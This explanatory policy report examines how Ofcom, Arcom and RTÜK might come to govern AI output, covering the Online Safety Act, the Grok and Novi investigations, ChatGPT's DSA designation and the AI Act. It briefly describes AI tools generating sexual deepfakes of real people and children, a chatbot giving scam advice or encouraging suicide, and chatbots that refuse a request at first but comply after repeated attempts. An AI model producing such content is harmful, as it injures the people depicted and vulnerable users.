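# Could national broadcast and media regulators become de facto AI content regulators?

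## What media regulators do and what regulating AI content would mean

A media regulator is a public authority that licenses broadcasters or supervises audiovisual and online content. Examples include Ofcom in the United Kingdom, Arcom in France and RTÜK in Türkiye. All three grew out of the supervision of television and radio, and now also deal with online services. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Some of its output appears in programmes or on social media, where these regulators already have powers, but much of it is seen only by the person who requested it. Whether media regulators could end up deciding what AI systems may produce depends largely on whether powers designed for programmes can cover these private responses.

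### How a media regulator works

The licence is a media regulator's basic tool. A company needs one from the regulator to run a channel, and it comes with conditions. Türkiye's broadcasting statute (Law No. 6112), reproduced in Turkish with later amendments in Alomaliye's *Radyo ve Televizyonların Kuruluş ve Yayın* (2011), sets a ten-year licence term and requires separate licences for cable, satellite and terrestrial transmission. People who broadcast without a licence face one to two years in prison.

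Licence holders must also follow a content code. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, which dates from 2005, has sections on harm and offence, impartiality and accuracy in news, fairness to people who appear in programmes, and privacy. It also sets the 9pm "watershed" for mature content, which the Institute for Government's *What is Ofcom?* gives as a typical standard. In Türkiye, parliament wrote the principles into Article 8 of the statute. They include duties of truthfulness and impartiality, a ban on praising terrorism, and a ban on content contrary to "the national and moral values of the society" (English translation from the website of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). Some of these rules, such as the watershed, are easy to apply because anyone can check when a scene was broadcast. Rules on offence or moral values mean very little until the regulator decides a case, so they give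 it most of its discretion.

Regulators check content after transmission, and Article 6 of the Turkish law forbids anyone to vet it beforehand. They find breaches through complaints or their own monitoring. Ofcom's *Procedures for handling complaints, investigations and sanctions* (2016) provide for both, with separate procedures for content standards, for fairness and privacy, and for on-demand services. An edition of *Good Morning Britain* in March 2021 drew 54,453 complaints, the most for any programme in Ofcom's first twenty years, according to Ofcom (2023). This system works because every viewer saw the same thing and a copy survives. Turkish broadcasters, for example, must keep recordings for a year and hand them over on request.

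If the regulator finds a breach, it chooses from penalties of increasing severity. The explanatory notes to the *Communications Act 2003* (2003) put the maximum fine for a licensed television content service in the UK at £250,000 or 5% of qualifying revenue, whichever is greater, and Ofcom must first let the licence holder comment. Wiggin's *Ofcom Sanction Decision* summarises a case in which Ofcom fined the news channel GB News £100,000 over a February 2024 programme where an audience questioned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Ofcom found that the channel had not preserved due impartiality and ordered it to broadcast a statement of the findings.

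RTÜK has more power over individual programmes. For breaches of the more serious principles in Article 8, it can fine a broadcaster 2% to 5% of one month's advertising and other commercial revenue, suspend the programme up to five times, or have it removed from an on-demand service's catalogue. During a suspension, the channel fills the slot with educational material supplied by RTÜK, without advertising, and the responsible producer or presenter may not make or present another programme anywhere. Attacks on the integrity of the state, incitement to hatred, and praise of terrorism are treated as even more serious. If a channel repeats one of these breaches within a year, RTÜK suspends the whole channel for up to ten days, and it revokes the licence after a further repeat. For lesser breaches, RTÜK may issue a warning instead of a fine. A broadcaster can challenge a penalty in court, but filing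 the case does not pause the penalty.

### Three authorities and their move online

Ofcom, the Office of Communications, began work on 29 December 2003, replacing five bodies, including the Independent Television Commission and the Radio Authority. It oversees telecoms, post and the radio spectrum as well as media content. In 2018 it fined Royal Mail £50 million for breaking competition law, the largest fine of its first two decades. A government minister appoints the chair and non-executive members of its board, and the industries it regulates fund it through fees.

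Arcom is younger, having been formed on 1 January 2022 by the merger of the CSA, France's broadcasting regulator since 1989, and Hadopi, which had protected copyright online since 2009 (Arcom, 2023). Its board has nine members, who serve six-year terms. The President of the Republic appoints the chair, the presidents of the two houses of parliament appoint three members each, and the two highest courts choose one each, according to RIRM, a network of Mediterranean media regulators. The culture committee of the house concerned must also approve each parliamentary appointee by three fifths of the votes cast, as the chair of one such committee explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires culturelles et de l’éducation* (2025).

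Turkey's Radio and Television Supreme Council (RTÜK) also has nine members with six-year terms. Parliament elects them from candidates whom the party groups nominate in proportion to their seats. Law No. 6112, in force since March 2011, makes the council responsible for radio, television and on-demand services.

Regulators first moved beyond scheduled broadcasting with on-demand services, where viewers start a programme when they choose. Ofcom gained powers over these services in 2010, though an industry co-regulator handled most of the regulation until the end of 2015. Türkiye followed with its 2011 law, which RTÜK prepared with the European Union's 2010 directive on audiovisual media in mind, according to RIRM's *Creation and status*. In France, Arcom counted 148 subscription video services in 2022. Extending regulation to on-demand services was fairly natural because someone at the company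 still picks the programmes, so a regulator can treat a catalogue much like a schedule. The Turkish law does this by defining editorial responsibility as control over the selection of programmes in a schedule or a catalogue.

RTÜK then began licensing internet-only broadcasting. Merve Ergüney, a communication scholar at Samsun University, dates this to an article that parliament added to the law in March 2018 and a regulation of August 2019. Ofcom's remit grew to cover video-sharing platforms in 2020 and, under the Online Safety Act of October 2023, social media and search engines. Arcom oversees the measures that social networks, search engines and video platforms take against manipulated information and hateful content. Since May 2024 it has also been able to penalise and block pornographic sites that fail to keep minors out. Emmanuel Grégoire, the member of parliament who reported on an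 Arcom appointment in 2025, told the committee that lawmakers regularly expand Arcom's remit.

Responsibility for content had to be defined differently for video-sharing and social media, because nobody at a platform selects each upload and a regulator could not review them all. UK law therefore places system-level duties on platforms. They must assess risks across the service and run workable processes for reporting and removing harmful material. While the Online Safety Act was still a bill, the Institute for Government said it would allow fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher, and include a power to block services. The £18 million figure is 72 times the equivalent fixed sum for television licence holders.

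A chatbot fits neither arrangement well. The provider's software composes each reply, but at the user's prompting and usually for that user alone. The provider is only partly an editor, because it does not choose finished programmes, and there may be no uploader, because it does not host something that another person made.

### Where a provider can shape what comes out

This report distinguishes between the model, the service and the output, which people often conflate. The model is the trained system. The service is the product people use to access it, such as a chatbot app or an image tool inside a social network. An output is a single text, image, recording or video. The provider is the company that offers the service to the public, and it may have built the model or may rent it from another company. The same model can therefore be used in a general assistant, a homework helper and a companion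 app, and the same request can get a different reply from each.

A provider can intervene at several points. In training, the developer chooses the data and then rewards some kinds of answer over others. The provider can add system instructions, which are text placed ahead of the user's message, for instance to stop a homework helper from discussing other subjects. Separate filters can block a request before it reaches the model or an output before the user sees it. The provider also limits what users can do through product features, by choosing whether they can upload a photograph of a real person, whether the app checks their ages, and whether it has a button for sharing the result.

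The reach of a national regulator's order depends on which part of an AI service has to change. Retraining alters the model for everyone who uses that version, while filtering content or withholding a feature can be limited to one country. A provider that rents its model usually has control over instructions, filters and features but little say over the original training, so an order addressed to that company may leave the underlying model unchanged.

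### When a regulator becomes a de facto AI content regulator

"De facto AI content regulator" is a description and not a legal title. It fits a body whose decisions in practice shape what AI systems produce, whether or not a law gives it that task by name. Four tests help to decide whether the description fits:

1. Reach: the body has authority over the service that produces the output, or over a company that can make the provider change it.
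2. Standard: it applies a rule about content, which can concern a single item or the risks of a whole service.
3. Sanction: it can impose a cost that the provider would rather avoid, such as a large fine or a block.
4. Changed behaviour: the AI system produces something different as a result.

The last of these is the hardest to satisfy and to observe. "Behaviour" has to include the effects of instructions and filters as well as training, because users see only the final output. It should probably not include a provider's decision to withdraw from a country, since the system still answers everyone else as before. The cause of a change can also be unclear, because a company that tightens its image tool after a scandal may be responding to the press, a lawsuit or a different authority. A company statement that ties the change to the regulator would be better evidence, as would a difference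 in outputs that stops at the border. The regulator does not have to impose a formal penalty first. A letter can be enough if the provider believes that a fine or a block could follow.

A parliament could pass a law naming its media regulator as the supervisor of chatbots, but the regulator could still fail the fourth test if providers carried on unchanged. Conversely, a regulator whose governing law doesn't mention AI might change what chatbots produce by enforcing a general rule on harmful content.

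Rules for broadcasters who use AI are a separate matter. In April 2023, Ofcom's *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming* told licence holders that the existing Broadcasting Code would protect audiences from AI-made material on air, and advised them to consider whether their compliance checks needed changing. Ofcom's *Notes to broadcasters*, a running list of such guidance, shows no later title on AI or synthetic media up to late May 2026. This is consistent with TVBEurope's *Ofcom publishes latest approach to artificial intelligence*, which describes the regulator's approach as technology-neutral and outcomes-based, with a focus on the programme that reaches the audience. The duty falls on the broadcaster, not on the company that made the AI tool.

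Regulators are also starting to use AI. RadioToday's *Ofcom to test AI on broadcast news* (2026) reports that Ofcom plans to pilot language models for analysing news content at scale. RTÜK is further along. In November 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish media watchdog readies AI system to monitor over 800 channels* reported that installation of its Via+ system was 90% complete. The system can process 19,200 hours of speech a day, flag possible violations and draft reports for human experts to finish. RTÜK also intends to use it to track nearly all online media platforms. Automated monitoring could lead to many more cases against broadcasters under existing rules, but it gives RTÜK no authority over what a chatbot produces.

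### One clip in three places

Suppose somebody uses an AI video tool to make a ten-second clip of a real politician taking an envelope of cash. It never happened.

If a television channel shows the clip as genuine in its news, several parts of the UK's Broadcasting Code could apply, including the rules on materially misleading content, due accuracy in news and unfair treatment of individuals. In Türkiye, the channel is liable even if a third party produced the material. Ofcom and RTÜK each have the reach, standard and sanction to act, but only against the channel, so they would be regulating a broadcaster's use of AI. The channel might respond by sacking an editor or buying detection software, but the video tool would still make the same clip.

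Suppose a user then posts the clip on a social network. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that AI-generated content shared by users on such a service counts as user-generated content, and that Ofcom regulates it in the same way as content made by a human. The platform has duties over illegal content and content harmful to children. A false and damaging clip that is neither illegal nor harmful to children could breach the television code and still fall outside the online rules. Arcom would look at the platform's measures against manipulated information. RTÜK's position is weaker, because the 2018 article does not treat a platform as a broadcasting operator unless it is dedicated to carrying radio, television or on-demand programmes. Even a successful intervention removes the post without changing the video tool, unless the tool is built into the network, in which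 case the company responsible for the posts can also change the tool.

In the last version, the user makes the clip, watches it and shows it to nobody. There is no broadcaster or platform, no other viewer to complain, and no recording that a regulator could routinely request. The Turkish definition of a media service excludes personal communication and requires programmes to be offered to the public under somebody's editorial responsibility. It is arguable whether talking to a machine is personal communication, but one viewer is hardly the public. The only company a regulator could turn to is the provider of the AI service. As of December 2025, Ofcom held that a chatbot fell outside the Online Safety Act if it let people interact only with the chatbot itself, did not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and could not generate pornographic content.

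## How chatbots are coming under Ofcom in the United Kingdom

Private conversations with a chatbot, which are now outside Ofcom's remit, may come under it in 2027. On 8 December 2026 the British government opened a consultation on bringing standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act. By then Ofcom had spent most of a year finding out how far the existing Act could apply to chatbots. It had opened one investigation over images made with the chatbot Grok and another into a companion chatbot.

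### Which services the Act covers

The Act became law on 26 October 2023. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) expects it to be fully implemented by mid-2027. It covers three types of service. A user-to-user service, such as a social network, lets people share messages, images or other material. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The third type publishes pornographic images, video or audio, and must use effective age checks to keep children from accessing them. The government has estimated that at least 100,000 services in Britain and abroad fall under the Act, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

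As Ofcom reads the Act, it covers a chatbot that meets one of the three definitions or is part of a service that does. None of the definitions depends on whether a machine made the content. A chatbot whose users can share its pictures with one another meets the first definition, and one that searches several websites before answering meets the second. A standalone chatbot that cannot generate pornography meets none of them, whatever else it produces.

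This leads to odd results. Two chatbots could give a user the same advice on running a romance scam, one having found it on the web and the other having learned it in training. Ofcom can ask the first provider what it does about fraud, but it has no such power over the second provider.

The Act could also cover one answer from a chatbot app with web search but not the next. In a statement of 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the main safety duties, in Part 3 of the Act, apply to AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or through search results. An image that a chatbot generates without searching is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or other users of the chatbot can receive it.

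Some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches even that far. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* accepts that an app is a user-to-user service if its chatbot has sharing features, but questions whether the output of a chatbot controlled by the provider counts as regulated content. The firm also points out that a service only has to act on content that meets the Act's definition of illegal. This can be hard to establish for a chatbot's reply, since many offences depend on what a person knew or intended.

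### What a covered service has to do

Since 16 March 2025, providers have had to carry out a risk assessment for illegal content, considering how people could encounter it on the service or use the service to commit an offence. The safety duties took effect a day later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets them out for user-to-user services. Providers must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material and intimate image abuse. They must also reduce the risk of anyone using the service to commit priority offences. If priority illegal content does appear, they must minimise the time it stays up and remove it swiftly once they are aware of it. They must also give users an easy way to report content and a complaints procedure that leads to action.

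The child-protection duties followed in July 2025 and go beyond illegal content. A service that children are likely to use must carry out a separate assessment of the risks to children. It must also have systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering the most harmful kinds of material, including pornography, which is lawful for adults. For pornography, those systems must include "highly effective" age assurance.

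These duties apply to a provider's systems, so a provider that took reasonable steps against the risk is not in breach because of one illegal image. Ofcom's codes of practice largely determine what counts as reasonable, and they list measures a provider can take to meet its duties. In a 2024 open letter on generative AI, Ofcom pointed services to measures such as naming a person accountable for compliance and running a content moderation function.

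Ofcom's codes are becoming more demanding. Ian Murray, the minister responsible for online safety, laid a new code and amendments to four others before Parliament on 16 November (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The updated codes recommend that relevant services use technology to detect previously unidentified abuse images and compare uploads with a database of known ones. They also recommend banning users who "generate, share or upload" child sexual exploitation and abuse content. The word "generate" would matter a good deal if similar codes applied to image generators.

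### The Grok investigation

Around the turn of 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to produce sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. They did much of this through Grok's account on the social network X, where the images could spread immediately. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and heard from xAI on 9 January. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into X's provider, but not xAI. Ofcom wanted to know whether the provider had assessed the risk of this imagery, done enough to stop users from encountering it, and taken it down quickly.

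X soon said it had introduced measures against such edits. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but continued with the case, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an analysis by CMS, another law firm.

Grok was also available as a standalone service run by xAI. On 3 February Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by this service, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. It was still demanding answers from xAI and considering a narrower investigation into whether the service had the age checks required for pornographic material. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, remarks that understanding this split requires more than a superficial knowledge of the Act. The split results from the difference between a model and a service. Ofcom had authority over X as a place where people share content, and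 it could act on Grok's images only as content that users might encounter there.

Criminal law was moving faster than regulation. From 6 February 2026 it was an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. A person who typed such a request into standalone Grok could be committing a crime, but the company providing that service had no duty under the Online Safety Act to assess the risk of illegal images.

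In its next substantial update, on 14 October, Ofcom (2026) reported that some age-restricted pornography on X had remained visible, only in specific conditions, to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. The problem had no direct connection with the Grok reports. X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case without making any findings. The investigation now covers only illegal content. Nine months after opening it, Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, in which it tells a company which duties the company appears to have broken. The company may reply before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom said it aimed to publish a further update by the end of the year.

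The age-gate episode shows that Ofcom can get a platform to make changes without issuing a fine or even a finding. But the change affected who could see existing posts, so it does little to satisfy the fourth test, which requires an AI system to produce something different. X's earlier measures on image editing come closer to meeting that test, although by then Ofcom was only one of several authorities pressing the company.

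### Novi and the age-check route

Ofcom's other case concerns joi.com, a service built around AI where users chat with companion characters. Ofcom (2026) announced an investigation into its provider, Novi Ltd, on 15 January 2026. The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025 and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

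The legal basis is narrow. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) cites two sections of the Act. Section 12 requires age assurance to keep children from pornography, and section 36 requires a provider to assess whether children can access its service and keep a written record. Section 12 applies to user-to-user services, so Ofcom appears to be treating joi.com as one of these and not just as a private chatbot. The case is part of a wider programme on age checks, which Ofcom began in January 2025 with sites that publish their own pornography and extended that July to sites where users share it.

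Ofcom still listed the Novi case as open in June 2026 and had published no outcome. Even a finding against the company would mainly affect who can use the service. An adult who passed the age check could have the same conversations as before, and the characters would not need retraining. Age checks are therefore a weak way to influence what a chatbot produces, though a provider might remove sexual content altogether if checking ages costs too much.

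### How Ofcom finds out what a chatbot does

Ofcom can wait for television viewers to complain and then ask for the recording, but it depends much more on the provider for information about private chats. Ofcom's main tool is the legally binding information request, which companies must answer accurately, completely and on time or risk a fine. It sent its first requests to X in the week after it opened the Grok case, and sent more later. Companies have resisted such demands, so far without much success. Meta, X and TikTok went to court over requests for data about their content moderation, and Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that they failed to show the requests were disproportionately burdensome.

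Ofcom also runs its own tests. In February 2026 it announced what Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, calls a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) describes how its researchers use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices to access the service as any other customer would, and record what they observe. In June Ofcom announced regular research with fictional accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds on social media and video services, and said it was also studying AI chatbots (*Transparency notice*, 2026).

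Tests of this kind let researchers check what a service does without relying on its provider's account, and researchers can repeat them after a company promises a fix. But the tests can miss failures, because a chatbot may refuse a request at first and comply on the fifth attempt, or only after an hour of conversation, and a tester has to think of the right approach. Internal records of blocked requests and user reports would show more, but Ofcom needs the provider's cooperation to get them.

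Ofcom might have to deal with a growing number of chatbot conversations. Its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about eight in ten British children and two thirds of adults now use AI chatbots, and that some in both groups use them for companionship. Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on companion services, on the same day in November. The usage figures don't measure how often chatbots produce something illegal or harmful, but they do explain why the government no longer treats private chatbot conversations as marginal.

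### A power to change the Act by regulation

In February 2026, less than two weeks after Ofcom's statement on xAI, the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill instead of writing a new AI law. The bill was already well on its way through Parliament and became an Act in April.

The amendment lets a minister alter the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation (regulations made under an existing Act), which Parliament can normally approve or reject but cannot rewrite. While the proposed power was still before Parliament, CMS described it as a broad one for dealing with harms from illegal AI-generated content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* adds that it covers the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The power applies to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content, so it could cover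 a photo editor or a programming assistant as well as chatbots.

On 8 December the government set out how it might use the power. Its consultation runs for seven weeks, until 26 January 2027, and it will lay regulations in Parliament later that year, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the department responsible for media policy. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) makes clear that the government has already decided to close the gap and is seeking views on how to do it.

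The main proposal is a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. A chatbot would no longer have to resemble a social network or a search engine to come under the Online Safety Act. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act for a user, such as assistants that can send messages or fill in forms. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds code generators to this list and says the government is considering targeted exemptions.

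DCMS says providers in the new category would have to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal material and reduce that risk. The harms the government has in mind include child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorist content, and encouragement of suicide or self-harm.

This duty resembles the one on social media, but it would work differently for chatbots. A social network can meet much of its obligation by finding and deleting bad posts. Deleting a private chatbot reply would come too late, because its only reader has already seen it. The provider would therefore have to act earlier, by filtering requests and outputs, changing the system instructions, or training the model to refuse. As a result, duties on illegal content would affect an AI system's behaviour much more directly than they do when the same content appears on a platform.

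This process will be slow. Almost 17 months passed between the Online Safety Act becoming law and the first safety duties taking effect, because Ofcom first had to write and consult on its codes and guidance. Smith (2026) argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that a structure requiring dozens of such documents was always likely to take years. Ofcom could adapt its existing codes for AI services, which should save some time. Still, if Parliament approves regulations in the second half of 2027, providers may well not face enforceable duties until 2028, when the services covered by the consultation could look quite different.

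### The size of a fine

Fines are capped at £18 million or 10% of a provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the 10% cap applies once that revenue passes £180 million. A company with £2 billion in qualifying revenue could be fined up to £200 million. For a start-up with £5 million, the cap is £18 million, more than three times its annual revenue.

The cap is therefore harshest, relative to size, for small providers, including some of the companion apps that worry the government most. Large developers face much bigger potential fines in absolute terms, because their worldwide revenue counts even if few of their users are British. The maximum is a poor guide to what Ofcom would impose. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can also ask a court to block a service in the UK, although it has said it is unlikely to do so routinely.

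### Should the Act cover private conversations?

The government argues for consistency, because two chatbots that pose a similar risk can currently carry different protections if only one of them searches the web or has a sharing button. DCMS cites Grok, because Ofcom could investigate the images on X but could not deal with the standalone service in the same way. It also argues that private conversations can be especially risky, because they may go on for hours without a parent or regulator noticing.

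The strength of the argument for equal duties depends on the harm. If a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to commit suicide, all the damage is done within the conversation, whether or not the app has a sharing button, so the existing boundary is very hard to defend. Most of the harm from terrorist propaganda comes from distribution, and platforms already have duties when a user posts it. Abuse images fall in between, because sharing them makes the harm worse but making them is already a serious offence. On balance, the argument seems right for the worst content, but it does not show that every AI tool needs the same rules as a social network.

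One constitutional objection is that Parliament spent years arguing over the scope of the Online Safety Act, and a minister will now be able to widen it through regulations that receive far less scrutiny. The government can reply that Parliament knowingly granted this power and limited it to illegal content and priority offences, and that technology changes too fast for a new Act each time. Pinsent Masons quotes the government's wish to "act fast … within months". The limit to illegal content is a safeguard, because a minister could not use the power to ban political opinions that the criminal law allows. It is a weaker safeguard against broad regulation, because regulations that members of parliament cannot amend will largely determine which tools fall under the Act and what their providers must do.

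Privacy is a harder problem. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and things they would not say to a friend. A legal duty to prevent illegal outputs gives providers a reason to monitor those conversations more closely and perhaps to keep records of them. The November codes already recommend detection technology and user bans for some services that host shared content. Supporters of the extension can answer that Ofcom would judge the provider's systems and would not need to read anyone's chats. The provider's software also already processes every message, so an automatic filter adds less intrusion than it would to a letter or a phone call.

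That answer addresses state surveillance better than it addresses corporate caution. Smith lists over-removal of users' content and effects on privacy among the standing complaints about the Act. A chatbot provider would face similar incentives, because it risks a large fine if its precautions against illegal outputs are inadequate but loses very little when it refuses a lawful request, such as one from a novelist writing about a terrorist cell. Wrongful refusals are also harder to notice than wrongful deletions. A user whose lawful post is deleted by a platform knows it is gone and can complain, but a chatbot user may conclude that the software is not very good, and nobody else sees the refusal. Exemptions for small services would not solve this. A requirement to measure and report wrongful refusals might help, if Ofcom included one in its codes.

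The third objection is that a provider could hardly offer a general-purpose tool if it had to prevent every illegal use. The same model can draft a bank's letter to its customers and a fraudster's imitation of it, and often only the user's later conduct makes the text criminal. Similarly, a script from a code generator can be used to test a company's defences or to attack them. However, the Act's duties are proportionate, so a provider would have to show only reasonable precautions, and the proposed exemptions could take low-risk services out of scope entirely. Whether this is enough depends on details that the government has yet to settle. A coding assistant sold to businesses should not face the same measures as a companion app aimed at teenagers.

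### A regulator in law, for illegal content

If the regulations go ahead, Ofcom will be an AI regulator by statute rather than de facto, with explicit authority over providers, a legal standard to enforce, and the power to impose a substantial penalty. It could still fail the fourth test, because a provider could produce a thorough risk assessment and barely change its chatbot.

Ofcom would also hold chatbots to a different standard from the one it applies to television. Parliament and the courts decide what is illegal, and Ofcom decides which precautions are adequate. The Broadcasting Code's rules on offence and due impartiality would not apply to chatbots, so someone who thought a chatbot's account of an election was slanted could not bring the kind of complaint that led to the GB News fine.

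Rules for children may be the first to extend beyond illegal content. The News International reports that Britain also plans to ban sexual chatbot interactions with minors and to require breaks in use for under-18s. Compulsory breaks would apply to lawful conversations as well.

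## What Arcom can and cannot do under French and European law

The British government can extend Ofcom's authority to chatbots by amending a British law. France has much less freedom to do this for Arcom, because two EU laws already cover most of what such an amendment would regulate. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act regulates AI systems and the companies that provide or use them. National authorities enforce parts of both laws, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the main enforcer for the best-known chatbots.

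### How the Digital Services Act divides the work

A committee report from the Assemblée nationale describes two levels of supervision under the Digital Services Act. The Commission supervises very large services, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. The Commission named the first 17 platforms and two search engines in April 2023. Each country's Digital Services Coordinator supervises smaller services that have their main establishment there. Arcom is the French coordinator and works alongside the CNIL, which enforces data protection law, and the DGCCRF, the government's consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate.

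Where a service's users live does not affect this division. If a companion app has three million users, most of them French, and its European headquarters is in Dublin, the Irish coordinator supervises it. Arcom can forward complaints from French parents and ask the Irish coordinator to look into the app, and the coordinator must reply within two months, but Arcom cannot fine the company. An American company with no office in the EU must appoint a legal representative in one member state, and that state's coordinator then supervises it. Arcom could act directly only if the company appointed nobody, in which case every other coordinator could too.

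Only the Commission can enforce the systemic risk duties of very large services. The coordinator in the company's home country, which is Ireland for many of the large American companies, may still enforce ordinary duties, such as providing a working system to report illegal content, unless the Commission has opened a case on the same matter. Arcom sits on the European Board for Digital Services, where the national coordinators advise the Commission. The Commission will consult the board in its case over scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Arcom can comment there, but the Commission decides on any fine, which can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

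### ChatGPT as a search engine

EU legislators finished the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The Act has no category for chatbots, so a chatbot has to qualify as something else, such as an online platform or a search engine. An online platform stores material that users provide and spreads it to the public, which a private chatbot doesn't do. A search engine lets users search "in principle, all websites". This is narrower than the British definition, so a legal research assistant that consulted a dozen databases could be a search service in the UK but not under EU law. A chatbot with no web access and no sharing features meets neither EU definition, so the Digital Services Act has the same gap that the British government wants to close.

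On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Act. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), its search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

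The choice of category affected liability, because online platforms are generally not liable for illegal material that users post until they know about it. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI this protection. The Commission's reason for the choice was more practical. In May, a source there told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct users to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different if it were part of a social network, as Grok is.

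Most conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and lawyers disagree about whether the new duties apply to them. Stan reads the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess, along with those from the design of its service. They also point out that a model's training affects how it selects and cites sources, so an assessment of search answers has to examine the model anyway.

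The wider reading seems more workable, because the same model may write answers with and without a search. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to stop giving wrong voting dates when it searched, the correction would probably carry over to conversations without a search. But OpenAI could instead add a filter that runs only in search mode, and the Commission would then have to decide whether that was enough. In either case, the Commission decides, with help from the Irish coordinator. Arcom's only formal role in supervising ChatGPT is its seat on the board, however many French people use it.

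### The Commission's case over Grok

Grok raises fewer problems of definition, because X was already a very large platform when the scandal over sexual deepfakes broke. The Commission opened its case against X on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom opened its own. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the network, including the spread of illegal images and harm to users' well-being. It also covers whether X produced the report on Grok that platforms owe the Commission before they launch a feature with a critical impact on their risks. On the same day, the Commission extended a case it had opened in December 2023 to cover X's systems for recommending posts.

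The strongest evidence against X so far is in its own risk reports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also distinguishes three variants of Grok and, after examining its legal and technical links to X, concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. If the Commission agrees, it could deal with the image tool itself, which Ofcom could not do with standalone Grok.

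The case was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Cases this long are not unusual. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam adverts. Meta can still contest those findings, but they already list specific measures for it to consider, such as verifying advertisers' identities. A similar list for X could include limits on editing photographs of real people, which would directly change what Grok produces.

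Arcom could not have opened the European Commission's case against X over Grok. X's European establishment is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator is assisting the Commission, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to chatbots whether or not they resemble search engines. It covers companies that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 50, on transparency, is the part closest to a media regulator's work and began to apply on 2 August 2026.

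Article 50 places some duties on providers and others on "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use an AI system in their work. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output with a watermark or another signal that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose when AI has written or altered text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A separate duty covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features.

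In July 2026 the EU partly postponed the marking duty. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, gave providers of generators already on the market a few more months to add the marks. New generators had to comply from August, and the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes also applied from then. On 20 July, less than two weeks before the start date, the European Commission published guidelines on who has to do what, according to its *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

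None of this governs what an AI system may say. A chatbot that discloses that it is a machine can still give a slanted account of an election, and a labelled deepfake of a politician complies with Article 50 even if it is cruel or misleading. The deployer duties also don't apply to private individuals who use AI for personal purposes. A voter who made the clip of a politician taking an envelope of cash and posted it as a joke would have no duty under Article 50 to label it, but a campaign team would.

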